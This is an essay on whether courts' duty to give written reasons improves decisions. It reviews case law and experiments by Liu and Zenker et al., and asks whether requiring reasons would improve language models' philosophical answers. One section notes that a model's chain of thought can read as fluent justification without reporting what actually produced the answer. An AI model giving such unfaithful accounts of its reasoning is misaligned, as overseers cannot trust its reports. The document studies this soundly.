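# The duty to give reasons: whether written judicial opinions improve decisions, and whether the same requirement would improve AI reasoning about philosophy

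## What the duty to give reasons requires of courts

A reasoned opinion is a court's written statement of its decision and the grounds for it. English lawyers call it a judgment. Many legal systems impose a duty to give reasons, which makes a decision defective if the judge does not adequately state its grounds. A higher court can then set the decision aside even if nobody has shown that the wrong side won.

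The common law, the judge-made law that England passed on to Canada, Australia and the United States, historically contained no duty to disclose reasons. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin recounted in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. R.E.M* (2008) that a losing party appealed against the court's order, and the court's explanation was irrelevant to the appeal. English judges mostly gave their decisions orally. In *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, Milner attributes the American change to written opinions partly to a shortage of trained lawyers and to distances that kept people from travelling to hear a court, and partly to a belief that written law restrains power. Connecticut required written decisions in 1784, and the US Supreme Court gave up oral opinions in 1834.

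American courts therefore adopted written opinions for reasons that had little to do with how well judges think. But many judges now believe that writing improves their thinking, and that a decision with written reasons is more likely to be right. Whether they are correct also matters outside the courts, because a developer could require an AI system to give written reasons for its answers to philosophical questions, and would then want to know whether the answers had improved or only become more convincing.

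### The parts of an opinion

Most opinions set out the facts, the issues, the parties' arguments, the governing law, the application of that law to the facts, and an order. The English Court of Appeal's judgment in *GLAS SAS (London Branch) v European Topsoho SARL & Ors* (2025) has all six parts. Three judges reviewed a short oral ruling by a deputy judge of the High Court, and Lady Justice Falk wrote the judgment.

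European Topsoho, a Luxembourg company, issued €250 million of bonds, with GLAS as trustee, and defaulted on them in 2021. One of its managers then had the company transfer a block of valuable shares to another company, Dynamic, for one euro. Dynamic said it held the shares as nominee for Xinbo, a partnership in the same Chinese group. GLAS sued to reverse the transfer. One judge ordered Dynamic to pay €9 million into court if it wished to defend the claim, another ordered it to return the shares, and Dynamic did neither. Xinbo then joined the case as a defendant, missed the deadline for filing its defence and asked for more time. The deputy judge allowed Xinbo to defend only if it filed its defence, paid €10 million into court and got Dynamic to hand over the shares.

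An issue is a question that the court must answer to decide the case. Falk had to decide two issues: whether the deputy judge had given adequate reasons and, if he had not, whether his conditions were right anyway. She set out Xinbo's arguments on the second issue under seven headings, including that Xinbo and Dynamic were separate legal entities and that a six-week delay did not justify such a heavy response.

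The governing law consists of the rules and earlier decisions that bear on the issues. For example, a procedural rule lets English courts attach conditions to their orders. Under *Huscroft v P&O Ferries*, a 2010 appeal decision, the court should also identify the purpose of a condition and satisfy itself that the condition is a proportionate and effective way to achieve it.

Most of the work is in application, the step that joins the law to the facts. Falk pointed out that Xinbo's own defence depended on Dynamic being its nominee, so Xinbo could hardly argue that it might be unable to direct what Dynamic did with the shares. Xinbo had also paid for Dynamic's part in the litigation and used the same lawyers. Dynamic's defaults therefore counted against Xinbo, and the purpose of the conditions was to stop Xinbo from running the same weak defence without paying what Dynamic had refused to pay.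 Falk considered the sum proportionate because an earlier judge had put the outstanding damages claim at €18 million on conservative assumptions. The order comes last and is the part with legal force. The court dismissed the appeal and the conditions stood.

The deputy judge's ruling was six paragraphs long. It made an order and referred the parties to other documents for the facts, but it did very little to apply the law to those facts. The judge spoke of an "air of surreality" about Xinbo's position and said of the €10 million that "it strikes me as a round figure". Falk and her colleagues held that this did not adequately explain the result to the parties or to an appeal court. She recommended a method that Lord Justice Males had set out in 2019, in which a judge identifies the issues, marshals the evidence on each, and says why the main evidence is or is not convincing.

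### How much explanation the law demands

The modern English rule comes from *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, reported in 2000. According to the law report in The Independent, the central question at trial was whether a property was subsiding when a surveyor first inspected it. Both sides called experts. The judge preferred the defendants' experts but did not explain why in a 29-page judgment, and the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial on that ground alone. Lord Justice Henry said that the extent of the duty depends on the kind of dispute, in a passage that Hill (2026) reproduces at length in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*. If two witnesses remember an event differently, the judge may have nothing to add beyond saying which one he believes, but if each side has offered analysis, he must engage with it and explain why one case is better.

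*Flannery* encouraged so many losing parties to complain about judges' reasons that the Court of Appeal returned to the subject two years later, in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick*. Lord Phillips, giving the judgment, set a lower standard than many of those appellants had hoped for. A judge must identify the issues that were vital to the conclusion and explain how he resolved them. He can do this briefly, without dealing with every argument or mentioning every factor that influenced him. The parties, especially the loser, must be able to see why one side won. If a party who knows the evidence and the submissions can work out from them why the judge decided as he did, that party cannot complain that the reasons were inadequate.

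Hill considers *English* still the leading authority, and recent decisions have applied it without changing the standard. *GLAS* adapts it to short procedural hearings, where a judge with many cases to hear may leave out background and settled law but must still record the critical steps in the reasoning. In January 2026, the High Court took the same approach to a professional disciplinary tribunal in *Green v Nursing and Midwifery Council*.

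Canadian courts take a functional approach, asking whether a judge's reasons serve the purposes of the duty to give them. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sheppard* (2002). Colin Sheppard was tried for possessing two stolen windows worth $429. Nobody had found the windows, and the only evidence connecting him with them came from a former girlfriend who had gone to the police two days after a bitter separation. The trial judge convicted him in a single sentence that would have fit almost any conviction, stating that he had considered the testimony, the burden of proof and the credibility of witnesses.

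The Supreme Court of Canada held that the judge had made an error of law because nobody could tell whether he had considered the girlfriend's motive to lie, or the other people who had access to the unlocked truck from which the windows disappeared. Under the court's test, even imperfect reasons are sufficient if the parties can reasonably understand the decision and an appeal court can meaningfully review whether it was correct. In *R. v. Walker* (2008), the court extended the duty to acquittals and added that an appeal court may not intervene simply because it thinks a trial judge expressed the reasons poorly.

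In *R.E.M.*, unlike in *Sheppard*, the Supreme Court of Canada found the trial judge's reasons sufficient. The judge had convicted a man on three counts of sexual offences against his stepdaughter. The provincial appeal court set aside two of the convictions, partly because the judge had not explained why he rejected the man's plausible denial. The Supreme Court restored them because the judge had explained why he believed the complainant, and it followed that he disbelieved the man wherever their accounts conflicted. McLachlin wrote in the judgment that reasons should show why a judge reached a result, but need not show how the judge got there in a "watch me think" fashion. A judge can therefore discharge the duty by stating a logical basis for the verdict, without recording the thinking that led to it.

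In Europe, national courts also have a duty to give reasons under Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights. The article guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has read the duty into that guarantee. The standard authority is *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), in which a landlord wanted to evict the tenant of a Madrid bar for installing gaming machines. The tenant argued that the machines had been there for almost 28 years and that the landlord had only 15 years in which to sue, according to *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus*, from the Estonian human-rights guide inimoigustegiid.ee. The Spanish court found for the landlord without ruling on that argument. The Strasbourg judges could not tell whether it had overlooked the argument or silently rejected it, and they found that Spain had violated Article 6(1).

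They also said that Article 6 does not require a detailed answer to every argument, and that the extent of the duty varies with the nature of the decision. Lord Phillips, reviewing these cases in *English*, read them as requiring a national court to show that it had addressed the essential issues and how it had resolved them, but not to explain why it preferred one piece of evidence to another. The Strasbourg court still enforces the rule. In late 2025, it found a violation in *Gondert v. Germany*, where Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused, without giving reasons, to refer a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Flash News CEDH No 8 25*, a bulletin from ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, reports the decision.

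The United States is the exception, because judges there mostly decide for themselves whether to write. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather 2008) surveyed the American rules and found this to be true of both trial and appeal judges. But a federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must state findings of fact and conclusions of law, though the judge may do so orally. Minnesota judges must put in writing their reasons for departing from the state's sentencing guidelines. The federal appeals court in Chicago, by contrast, has a stated policy "to avoid issuing unnecessary opinions". Of the 42 states that have an intermediate appeal court, Milner counts nine that let it decide appeals without writing anything. American judges write some of the longest opinions in the world, but they also issue many rulings with no opinion.

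### What follows when reasons fall short

Appeal courts try to avoid a second trial, which is expensive and makes witnesses answer the same questions again. English advocates who notice a gap in a judge's reasons must point it out at once, so that the judge can fill it. If the case is still appealed, the higher court may search the trial record for grounds that plainly explain the result. It may also decide the matter afresh, as the Court of Appeal did in *GLAS* after a full day of argument. Canadian appeal courts may also supply a missing explanation if the record allows it. In *Sheppard* the record did not allow it, and the court upheld an order for a new trial.

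The Strasbourg judges have different powers, because they review the fairness of the procedure and not the merits of the case. They awarded Mr Ruiz Torija part of his costs, dismissed his claim for financial loss, and treated the finding of a violation as sufficient redress for the other harm he claimed.

Courts are wary of letting a judge repair reasons long after the decision. In *Eslami v North Tyneside Magistrates' Court* (2026), which Hill also discusses, the High Court found a magistrates' court's reasons inadequate and declined to invite it to supply more. English courts accept late explanations that clarify what the decision-maker originally had in mind. They generally don't admit wholly new reasons, because the decision-maker may, "consciously or unconsciously, defend or bolster the original decision". In *R. v. Teskey* (2007), a trial judge had delivered written reasons long after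 announcing the convictions. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada refused to consider them, because a reasonable observer might fear that he had worked backwards from the result. It ordered a new trial, with three judges dissenting.

Both courts were guarding against rationalisation, which is the construction of acceptable grounds for a conclusion reached on other grounds. Their safeguard detects it only when the reasons are given suspiciously late, so a judge can still rationalise undetected by giving reasons promptly.

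### Three purposes, and the one in question

Oldfather groups the purposes of judicial opinions into three: discipline, precedent and acceptance, or legitimacy. Having to write down the grounds for a decision should make the judge decide more carefully. Opinions also help later courts, which must follow a precedent (an earlier decision) or distinguish it, meaning they decline to follow it by pointing to a relevant difference between the cases. They can hardly do either if they know only who won. On legitimacy, Mr Justice Binnie wrote in *Sheppard* that without reasons "the judged are prevented from judging the judges", since voters do not approve individual decisions and the public can assess the courts only through the reasons they give.

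An opinion can serve precedent and acceptance even when the decision was badly considered, because it can still give later courts a clear rule and satisfy the public. The subject here is discipline, the causal claim that the same judge would decide the same case better if he had to write an opinion.

Judges have claimed in strong terms that giving reasons improves decisions. Lord Justice Henry said in *Flannery* that a requirement to give reasons "concentrates the mind", and that a decision which meets it is much more likely to rest soundly on the evidence. McLachlin wrote in *R.E.M.* that stating reasons draws a judge's attention to the salient issues and makes him less likely to overlook something important. She quoted an American appeal judge who had noticed in 1942 that a strong impression of the facts often gives way when one tries to put it on paper. American judges say "it won't write"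 when they cannot find a way to justify a result that seemed right in discussion.

This testimony deserves some weight because it comes from people who do the work, but it is one-sided in a way they could not easily correct. Judges remember being unable to write an opinion justifying their first decision, because that forced them to change their minds, but they have no such memory of wrong decisions that were easy to justify in writing. After reviewing psychological research on putting thoughts into words, Oldfather concluded that writing usually improves a decision or does it no harm, but could make some decisions worse, chiefly those that depend on a feel for complicated facts.

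Appeal courts' rulings on whether opinions are adequate also can't settle whether writing them improved the decisions. The legal test is whether a reader can follow the decision, which is a sensible test for an appeal court to apply but doesn't measure the effect of writing. In *GLAS*, the appeal court found the reasons inadequate but thought the order was right. In *Flannery*, the Court of Appeal found the 29 pages inadequate and sent the case back without deciding which experts had been correct about the subsidence.

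### Better reasoning and better rhetoric

A requirement to give reasons can improve a court's reasoning, which makes its conclusions better, or its rhetoric, which only makes them more convincing. It can also do both. The two effects are hard to tell apart by reading an opinion, because each makes the opinion fuller and more orderly.

Two of the cases above suggest how better reasoning would differ from a more persuasive opinion. If the judge in *Sheppard* had had to write a paragraph on why he believed the former girlfriend, he might have found that he had no good answer to her motive for lying, and acquitted. That would be better reasoning, if the evidence did leave a reasonable doubt. The treatment of the €10 million in *GLAS* is closer to the second kind of change. The deputy judge chose it as a round figure. Falk kept it, giving some weight to his choice, and said that if the sum needed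 justifying, the time that had passed and growing concern about the share price would justify it. She was open about what she was doing, and she regarded the payment as a sign of good faith that needed no exact calculation. Still, her judgment is more persuasive on that point than the original ruling, even though the amount is the same.

To tell the two effects apart, an investigator needs a measure of the decision's quality that does not depend on how good the opinion sounds. If the right answer is known, the investigator can compare the decision with it. If not, the investigator can test whether people who must give reasons are less easily swayed by something everyone agrees is irrelevant, such as a litigant's likeability. This test can detect some errors, but it cannot show that a decision without them is correct.

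### Why courts interest people who want AI to do philosophy

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of these models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A chain of thought resembles a judicial opinion in form and raises the same doubt about rationalisation. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the answer, and a chain of thought can be fluent and relevant without being faithful.

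A model can submit a mathematical proof to a checker and test a program by running it, but it has no comparable way to check an answer in philosophy. People who disagree about what we owe to future generations, or about whether an insect can suffer, often also disagree about what would make an answer correct. Judges have no agreed theory of correctness either. Some hold that the right answer depends on the words of the law, others look to its purpose, and others think that moral principle must also play a part. They still decide cases, under constraints that other lawyers can see and enforce. Colleagues with quite different theories of law can agree that a judge who ignores a central argument, or departs from a precedent without explanation, has made a mistake. If those constraints improve judges' conclusions, a developer could impose similar ones on a model without first settling what makes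 a philosophical answer true.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. A court's decision ends a dispute even if it is mistaken, and a precedent binds lower courts because of the rank of the court that set it. No philosopher has that authority over another, and no higher court can review claims about insect suffering. The lack of an agreed standard makes a disciplined procedure attractive in philosophy, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the procedure has improved a model's conclusions or only its prose.

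## Writing the reasons before deciding

Oldfather suggests two possible causes when a result that seemed right "won't write", as American judges put it. The earlier cases the judge was counting on may turn out to support the other side, or an argument that felt complete in his head may have a gap. Either discovery is useful only if the judge can still change his mind, so it matters whether he is a reason-first judge, who writes out the grounds before settling the outcome, or a decide-first judge, who writes them afterward.

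### What judges report about writing

In a 1981 book review, Rubin, a federal appeals judge in the American South, described how writing an opinion can change a judge's decision. A judge reads the parties' arguments, studies the record, and decides to affirm or reverse, but then finds that he cannot write a professionally acceptable opinion reaching that result. He starts again, and the new draft reaches the opposite result and meets his standards. By then, the result he first rejected looks correct to him. His colleagues, who had also been ready to decide the other way, accept the draft as the opinion of the court. Rubin thought that trying to explain a decision was the closest thing judges have to a laboratory, since they cannot rerun a case to see whether it comes out the same.

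After some sixteen years on the federal appeals court in Washington, Wald wrote in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that it was "not so unusual" for a judge to change the intended rationale, or even the result, because the judge could not write the opinion as planned. She thought this depended on the judge having time and feeling responsible for the opinion. Judges agonised for weeks or months over their published opinions. But about three quarters of the opinions that ended federal appeals in the year to September 1994 were unpublished, and judges wrote most of those within hours or days. She wrote that a judge who explains a settled result in a few hours has no occasion for self-doubt.

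Posner (2013), in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, called writing "a process of discovery", because the search for words often gives the writer new ideas. He urged newly appointed judges to write their own first drafts instead of editing their law clerks' work. In a 1995 article, he suggested why judges sometimes cannot write an opinion that supports the decision they had in mind. Reasoning that sounded good in the head can look half-baked on the page, he argued, because writers who read their own words begin to wonder how other people will react.

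Research on how people write gives this explanation some support. Oldfather draws on the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who distinguished two kinds of writing. Beginners mostly write down what they already know, while practised writers go back and forth between what they believe about the subject and what the text has to achieve. Problems in the text can then reveal problems in what the writer believes. For example, a writer who tries to define a key term because readers will not understand it may find that he has no clear idea of what it means, and have to rethink the whole point.

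Writing out the reasons usually changes the ground of a decision but not who wins. In Oldfather's example, a judge starts with the broad conclusion that the defendant should win. He narrows it to the ground that the plaintiff's own carelessness contributed to the harm, then has to work out why the plaintiff's conduct counts as careless. At any of these steps, he may have to return to an earlier one. In an easy case, writing changes nothing because settled law has already given the judge the answer.

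Three experienced judges describe the same thing, which is good evidence that it happens. Their accounts cannot establish how often it happens or whether the second result was better than the first. In Rubin's account, the judge and his colleagues thought the first result was right before he wrote and the second was right afterwards. He would have had the same experience if the first result had been correct but hard to write up in professional form.

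Posner also estimated that a substantial fraction of the civil appeals his court heard in oral argument were difficult, meaning that a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side. Testing whether an opinion "will write" cannot decide those cases. Posner assumed that a judge has settled the outcome, at least tentatively, before writing. He added that judges are former advocates and tend to treat the opinion as a brief for the side they have chosen. Wald likewise said that in virtually all cases the judge "picks her rhetoric to foreshadow the result", which she attributed to institutional constraints such as the need to win a colleague's vote. So the judges who vouch for the discipline of writing also say that they mostly decide first, and that writing occasionally overturns their decision.

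### An irrelevant fact and a relevant one

*Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu 2016), a University of Chicago dissertation, reports an experiment that compared serving Chinese judges who wrote reasons with similar judges who did not. In it, a response to an irrelevant fact was the sign of a bad decision.

Liu recruited 145 judges who were attending short training classes in Hangzhou in September 2016. Most came from local courts, and their average age was 34. They read about a case in which two men robbed a Ms Long in her car, taking a handbag containing 80,360 yuan, while a third man waited nearby on a motorcycle. She drove after them and knocked them down, and one of the robbers died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence, which meant an acquittal, or in excessive self-defence, which meant a conviction for manslaughter. They then chose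 a sentence.

About half the judges also read that Ms Long was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. These judges were told that the bribery would be tried separately, so it had no bearing on whether she had defended herself lawfully.

Liu combined this difference with three procedures, which made six groups. Some judges decided directly, with no time limit. Others first wrote down the legal and factual reasons that might justify each of the two verdicts. The rest had to wait one minute before continuing, and could use the time to reread the case.

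Among judges who decided directly, the bribe raised the average sentence from 0.74 years to 2.04. Among those who wrote first, it raised the average from 0.62 years to only 0.96. The one-minute pause had about the same effect as writing, with averages of 0.65 and 0.98 years.

The gap would also have narrowed if the procedure had made judges less responsive to everything in the file, and that would be no improvement. Liu therefore gave the same judges a second case, with an added fact that they ought to consider. A restaurant waiter whose wages were three months late stole 23,172 yuan from his co-workers. Half the judges also read that he had recently finished a prison sentence for theft, which is a reason for a longer term under Chinese law. This fact added about a year to the sentence whichever procedure the judges followed.

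Average sentences in Liu's two cases, in years:

| Procedure | Self-defence, no bribe | Self-defence, bribe | Theft, no earlier conviction | Theft, earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.74 | 2.04 | 3.20 | 4.25 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| Wait one minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 3.33 | 4.17 |

We would expect this pattern if writing improved decisions rather than just making them milder. It is also the best direct evidence from real judges considered here, so its weaknesses matter.

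The samples are small, with between 20 and 27 judges in each group in the self-defence case. The gap of 1.30 years among judges who decided directly is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The gap of 0.34 years among those who wrote first is not significant. These results do not establish that the two gaps differ, so they do not show that writing removed the bias. Liu needed to test the interaction, that is, whether the bribe had a smaller effect on the judges who wrote first.

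He estimated that writing reduced the effect by 0.96 years, with a standard error of 0.53. The reduction is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to complete elimination of the bribe's effect. The estimated reduction from the pause was almost the same, 0.97 years, but it was less precise and was not significant even at the 10 per cent level.

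The results for verdicts are less clear than those for sentences. Judges who decided directly convicted Ms Long 71 per cent of the time when they knew about the bribe and 56 per cent when they did not. Among those who wrote first, the rates were 57 per cent with that knowledge and 60 per cent without it, so the gap disappeared. Among those who only waited, the rates were 62 and 48 per cent, nearly as wide a gap as among those who decided directly. None of these differences is statistically significant, and Liu called the evidence on how writing works prima facie, not conclusive.

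The writing was also very different from a judicial opinion. Judges who wrote first took an average of 322 seconds to decide, against 206 for those who decided directly, so writing added only about two minutes. They also wrote reasons for both verdicts, whereas an opinion defends one. Liu cites an experiment in which car experts who discussed opposing reasons were less easily swayed by an irrelevant figure when they valued a car. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from considering the other side.

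In the theft case, the judges instead had to write why the sentence they were going to give was appropriate, which encourages a judge to choose first and then defend the choice. The two cases therefore differ in the kind of writing as well as the kind of fact. But the pause was the same in both cases, and it produced the same pattern as writing did. That supports Liu's view that the judges were discounting the bribe because it was irrelevant.

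The success of the pause suggests that writing itself may have no special benefit. Liu inferred that writing helps because it makes judges deliberate, in which case a judge could benefit as much from pausing to think. A minute's thought may be enough to correct a first emotional reaction to a corrupt official. It is less likely to be enough for the problem Rubin described, where a judge discovers that the law does not support his conclusion. Ms Long's case fitted on a page and raised one legal question. A minute's thought would not expose a missing step in a long argument about several statutes, and Liu did not test whether writing would.

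In the self-defence case, writing and waiting both lowered the judges' confidence. It averaged 71.6 per cent among those who decided directly, 64.4 per cent among those who wrote first and 65.7 per cent among those who waited. Liu took the drop as a sign that the judges' second thoughts conflicted with their first reaction. In the theft case, where he expected no such conflict, average confidence was 69.8 per cent for direct decisions, 70.1 per cent after waiting and 76.3 per cent after writing, though this last increase was only marginally significant.

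If Liu is right, a requirement to write reasons can improve a judge's decision while making him less certain of it. That would count in favour of the requirement, because a procedure that improved only the rhetoric would more likely make the writer more certain. Liu also remarked that the less confident judges were more likely to be correct, but this overstates the result. Nobody knows the correct sentence for Ms Long, and the experiment shows only that an irrelevant fact influenced some groups less than others.

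The judges could hardly have supplied this information themselves. When Liu asked how often their feelings about litigants influenced their decisions in practice, 73 per cent of those who answered said never or only in extreme circumstances.

Liu also published this work as a journal article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), which numbers the experiments differently. The dissertation's Study 3 is the theft case, but the article's Study 3 is a separate experiment on judges who delegate the writing of reasons.

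### Changing only the order

In the experiment with Ms Long, some judges wrote and others did not. Liu had made a stricter comparison in May 2016, with judges who were taking a class in academic writing at the same college. Everyone wrote reasons, and only the order varied. One group had to finish writing before the website showed them the page for the decision. The other group decided and then explained. (A language model can also produce its reasoning before or after its answer.)

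A poor man was rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle after her waters had broken. He hit a man, who spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the motorcyclist could easily pay. According to Liu, Chinese tort law required the motorcyclist to pay the full amount. The judges had to say whether they would reduce it because of his poverty and the emergency.

Twenty-four of the 37 reason-first judges awarded full compensation, compared with 14 of the 44 decide-first judges. The average award was 183,490 yuan in the first group and 138,402 in the second. A difference in verdicts this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, so this result is firmer than the interaction in the self-defence case. The difference remained when Liu controlled for the judges' age, gender, education, specialism and level of court.

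The judges who decided first were also more confident than those who wrote reasons first, at 69 per cent against 56 per cent. Both groups had written reasons by the time Liu asked about confidence, so writing alone cannot explain the difference. He suggested that the judges who decided first used their reasons to convince themselves that they had been right. This would be rationalisation, and it fits Posner's worry about opinions as briefs.

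The experiment shows that writing reasons before deciding can change the award, but it doesn't show which group decided better. Liu described full compensation as the law-abiding answer and attributed the lower awards to sympathetic instinct. Yet he also called the case close, and a judge who thinks courts may reduce an award that would ruin a family will regard the shift toward full compensation as a loss. Everyone can agree that the bribe should not count in the self-defence case, but the judges in the motorcycle case had to decide whether the man's predicament should count.

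Two companion experiments suggest that the shift may have little to do with reasons themselves. In one, Liu gave some judges legal arguments in plain language and others the same arguments in heavier legal language. In the other, he had some judges first define a difficult legal term that was irrelevant to the case. He reports that the legal language and the definition both made decisions less impulsive, much as writing first had done, while a promise to show the decisions anonymously to law students had no detectable effect. Some of the effect of writing reasons may therefore come from putting judges in a formal frame of mind. This makes them follow the rules more closely, which improves decisions when the rules are good and clearly apply to the case.

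### A pilot study in Sweden

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested a similar idea in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*. They mailed a questionnaire to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who have no legal training and sit beside the professionals in criminal cases. The questionnaire described an assault trial in which a witness, Tony T, turns out to have served two years in prison for weapons offences. The judges had to rate how much this damaged his credibility, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "strongly". Some first had to write down reasons why the conviction would affect his credibility and reasons why it would not.

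Among the 239 professionals who replied, writing made little difference. In the group that answered straight away, 76 per cent gave the conviction no weight, compared with 79 per cent of those who wrote reasons. Seven judges in the first group and none in the second thought the conviction clearly or strongly damaging. Zenker and colleagues calculated an 87 per cent probability that writing had reduced the weight professionals gave the conviction, and called this weak evidence. For the 372 lay judges the probability was 38 per cent, and those who wrote reasons gave the conviction very slightly more weight.

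One problem was that the scenario hardly biased anyone, so the technique had little to correct. The researchers also had no independent standard of the right answer. They treated lower ratings in the writing group as the sign that bias had been present, but did not assume that giving the conviction some weight was an error. They therefore could not tell a judge who had corrected a prejudice from one who had talked himself out of a sensible suspicion.

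The replies were also uneven. Of the 239 professionals, 143 answered the short questionnaire and 96 answered the one that asked for reasons. The researchers had also dropped anyone in the writing group who gave none. The judges who wrote reasons may have been more careful to begin with. A larger sample would be hard to find. Zenker and colleagues estimate that confirming such a small effect would take almost 13 million participants. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, since their reported effect size implies about 13,000, but that is still roughly twenty times the number of professional judges they could write to.

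The Swedish study is therefore too weak to count against Liu's result, and it adds little support. But the lay judges, who gave the conviction more weight to start with, showed no benefit from writing a few reasons, so it is harder to assume that doing so helps everyone.

### When putting a judgment into words makes it worse

Liu's judges became less responsive to something they should have ignored, but Oldfather worries that writing may also make judges less responsive to relevant details they cannot easily describe. He relies on what the psychologist Jonathan Schooler named verbal overshadowing, in which describing something impairs a person's ability to judge or recognise it.

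In the standard example, people asked to describe a face do worse at picking it out later. Describing it makes them concentrate on parts that are easy to name, such as the nose or the colour of the eyes, but people recognise faces largely by the relations between the parts, which are hard to put into words.

Schooler and his colleagues found a similar effect with riddles solved by sudden insight. In one, a prisoner whose rope is half as long as he needs escapes from a tower by dividing the rope in half and tying the halves together. The answer is that he unravelled it lengthwise. People who had to describe their thinking solved fewer of these riddles than people who didn't, but did equally well on ordinary logic problems.

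Timothy Wilson and Schooler extended the argument from recognition to choice in 1991. They had people rate strawberry jams in one experiment and college courses in another, and asked some of them to reflect on their ratings. Those people's ratings agreed less with experts' assessments than the others' did, probably because people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to state and give them too much weight. McMackin and Slovic found in 2000 that having to justify a choice made people worse at an aesthetic task, though it helped them with a task that called for analysis.

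Oldfather also drew on Ap Dijksterhuis's theory of unconscious thought. According to this theory, conscious attention can hold only about seven items at once, so people who deliberate about a complicated choice, such as which house to buy, focus on a few features that are easy to put into words. They would choose better if they took in the information carefully, thought about something else for a while and then decided. If that were true of judges, a duty to write reasons could worsen decisions that depend on weighing many facts together.

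Large replications have since produced very different results for the two lines of research. In 2014, Alogna and colleagues repeated Schooler's original experiment on faces in many laboratories. Participants watched a video of a bank robbery, then either described the robber or listed American states and their capitals. In the original study, those who described him had been 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. In the replication, the difference was only 4 points when participants wrote the description straight after the video, but 16 points when they wrote it twenty minutes later. Verbal overshadowing of faces is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing.

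In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues reported that the unconscious thought effect had failed to replicate. They tested 399 participants under the conditions that the effect's supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage for people who had been thinking about something else. They also reviewed the earlier experiments and found that the positive results came from small, unreliable samples.

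Oldfather wrote in 2008, before either replication, and warned that the research was thin. His examples of decisions that writing might harm were mostly quick rulings, such as whether a piece of evidence would prejudice a jury more than inform it, or whether the circumstances justify an emergency order. He chose these examples because they are unlike analysis, so Liu does not answer him by saying that judging is typically an analytical task. But Oldfather's case for leaving such rulings to intuition relied partly on the theory of unconscious thought. Without that theory, there is much less reason to think that a judge would weigh many factors better by not trying to put the weighing into words.

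Assessing whether a witness is telling the truth is the judicial task most like recognising a face. A judge may form an impression from tone, hesitation and posture that he could not fully describe, and in writing about it he would probably dwell on whatever was easiest to mention. This counts against requiring written reasons only if the impression was reliable. Posner regards such cues as unreliable and thinks they distract from what the witness said. If he is right, a judge who has to write down why he believes a witness may lose an impression that was misleading him anyway.

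The danger is more serious when a judge compares cases, as arguments from precedent require. Sean Lane and Schooler asked people to decide whether stories were analogous, and found that those who thought aloud noticed surface resemblances and missed deeper similarities of structure. Winston Sieck and his colleagues found the same when people justified their answers in writing. In law, two cases about dogs may have little in common, while the same principle may decide a case about a dog and a case about a leaking reservoir. Neither of the large replications tested analogies, so the finding rests on a few small experiments with people who were not judges. Oldfather thought a judge who writes at length might catch the mistake on rereading, and that expertise might protect against it. Sieck and his colleagues suggested that asking for more precise justifications could help.

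For cases where a judge must weigh factors that are hard to describe, Oldfather proposed a different kind of opinion, in which the judge would list everything he had considered without claiming to say exactly how much weight he gave each factor. This would give some assurance that he had not overlooked anything, and it would not push him towards the factors that are easiest to explain. It would also give readers less to criticise.

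The motorcycle case shows how hard it can be to tell whether writing reasons first helps or harms a decision. The rule that a person must pay for the damage he causes is easier to put into legal terms than the claims of a frightened man with a wife in labour. When the judges who wrote their reasons first awarded full compensation more often, they may have been resisting an impulse, as Liu believed, or giving too much weight to the consideration that was easiest to express.

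Experiments on faces and riddles cannot settle whether writing improves judges' decisions, because these have right answers that everyone accepts, and disputes about what the law should be often do not. Oldfather thought that writing could still help judges decide better by their own standards. A judge who believes that only the words of a statute matter may read them more carefully if he has to explain them, even if his colleagues reject his approach.

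## Answering the arguments of the losing side

Liu asked the judges in his self-defence case to write reasons for both verdicts, but they had to think of the reasons themselves. A judge working that way can overlook an objection, or write down only the ones he already knows how to answer. Responsiveness requires a judge's reasons to deal with the parties' main arguments, so the losing side chooses the objections, usually with a lawyer's help. That side has a strong incentive to choose the ones that are hardest to answer.

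### Taking part by arguing

*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, gives the best-known explanation of why courts owe the parties an answer. Fuller defined adjudication by how the people affected take part in it. In an election they vote, while in court they present proofs and reasoned arguments, and the institution guarantees that somebody will listen. A judge at a livestock fair may let the farmers argue, but his office doesn't require it, so he isn't adjudicating in Fuller's sense. Fuller added that nobody condemns a voter for falling asleep in front of the television as they would a judge for sleeping through counsel's argument.

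He concluded that a court must be able to defend its decision on general grounds. If litigants can influence the result only by arguing, a court that does not even claim to decide rationally makes the whole proceeding a farce. By contrast, two farmers who trade potatoes for onions need only say that the deal suited them both.

Fuller's argument concerns what courts owe to litigants, so it would hold even if answering their arguments never changed a judge's mind. But it does not require a written answer. A judge could listen carefully, decide rationally and write nothing, although the litigants would then have to trust that he had paid attention.

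### Which arguments need an answer

In *English*, Lord Phillips limited the duty to the vital issues. The High Court applied a similar limit to arbitrators, the private judges who settle many commercial disputes, in *Buyuk Camlica Shipping Trading and Industry Co Inc v Progress Bulk Carriers* (2010). Under that decision, arbitrators must deal with every essential issue the parties put to them, but need not address every argument about it. An issue can also become irrelevant during their deliberations. If they find that there was no contract, for instance, they need not decide whether anyone broke it.

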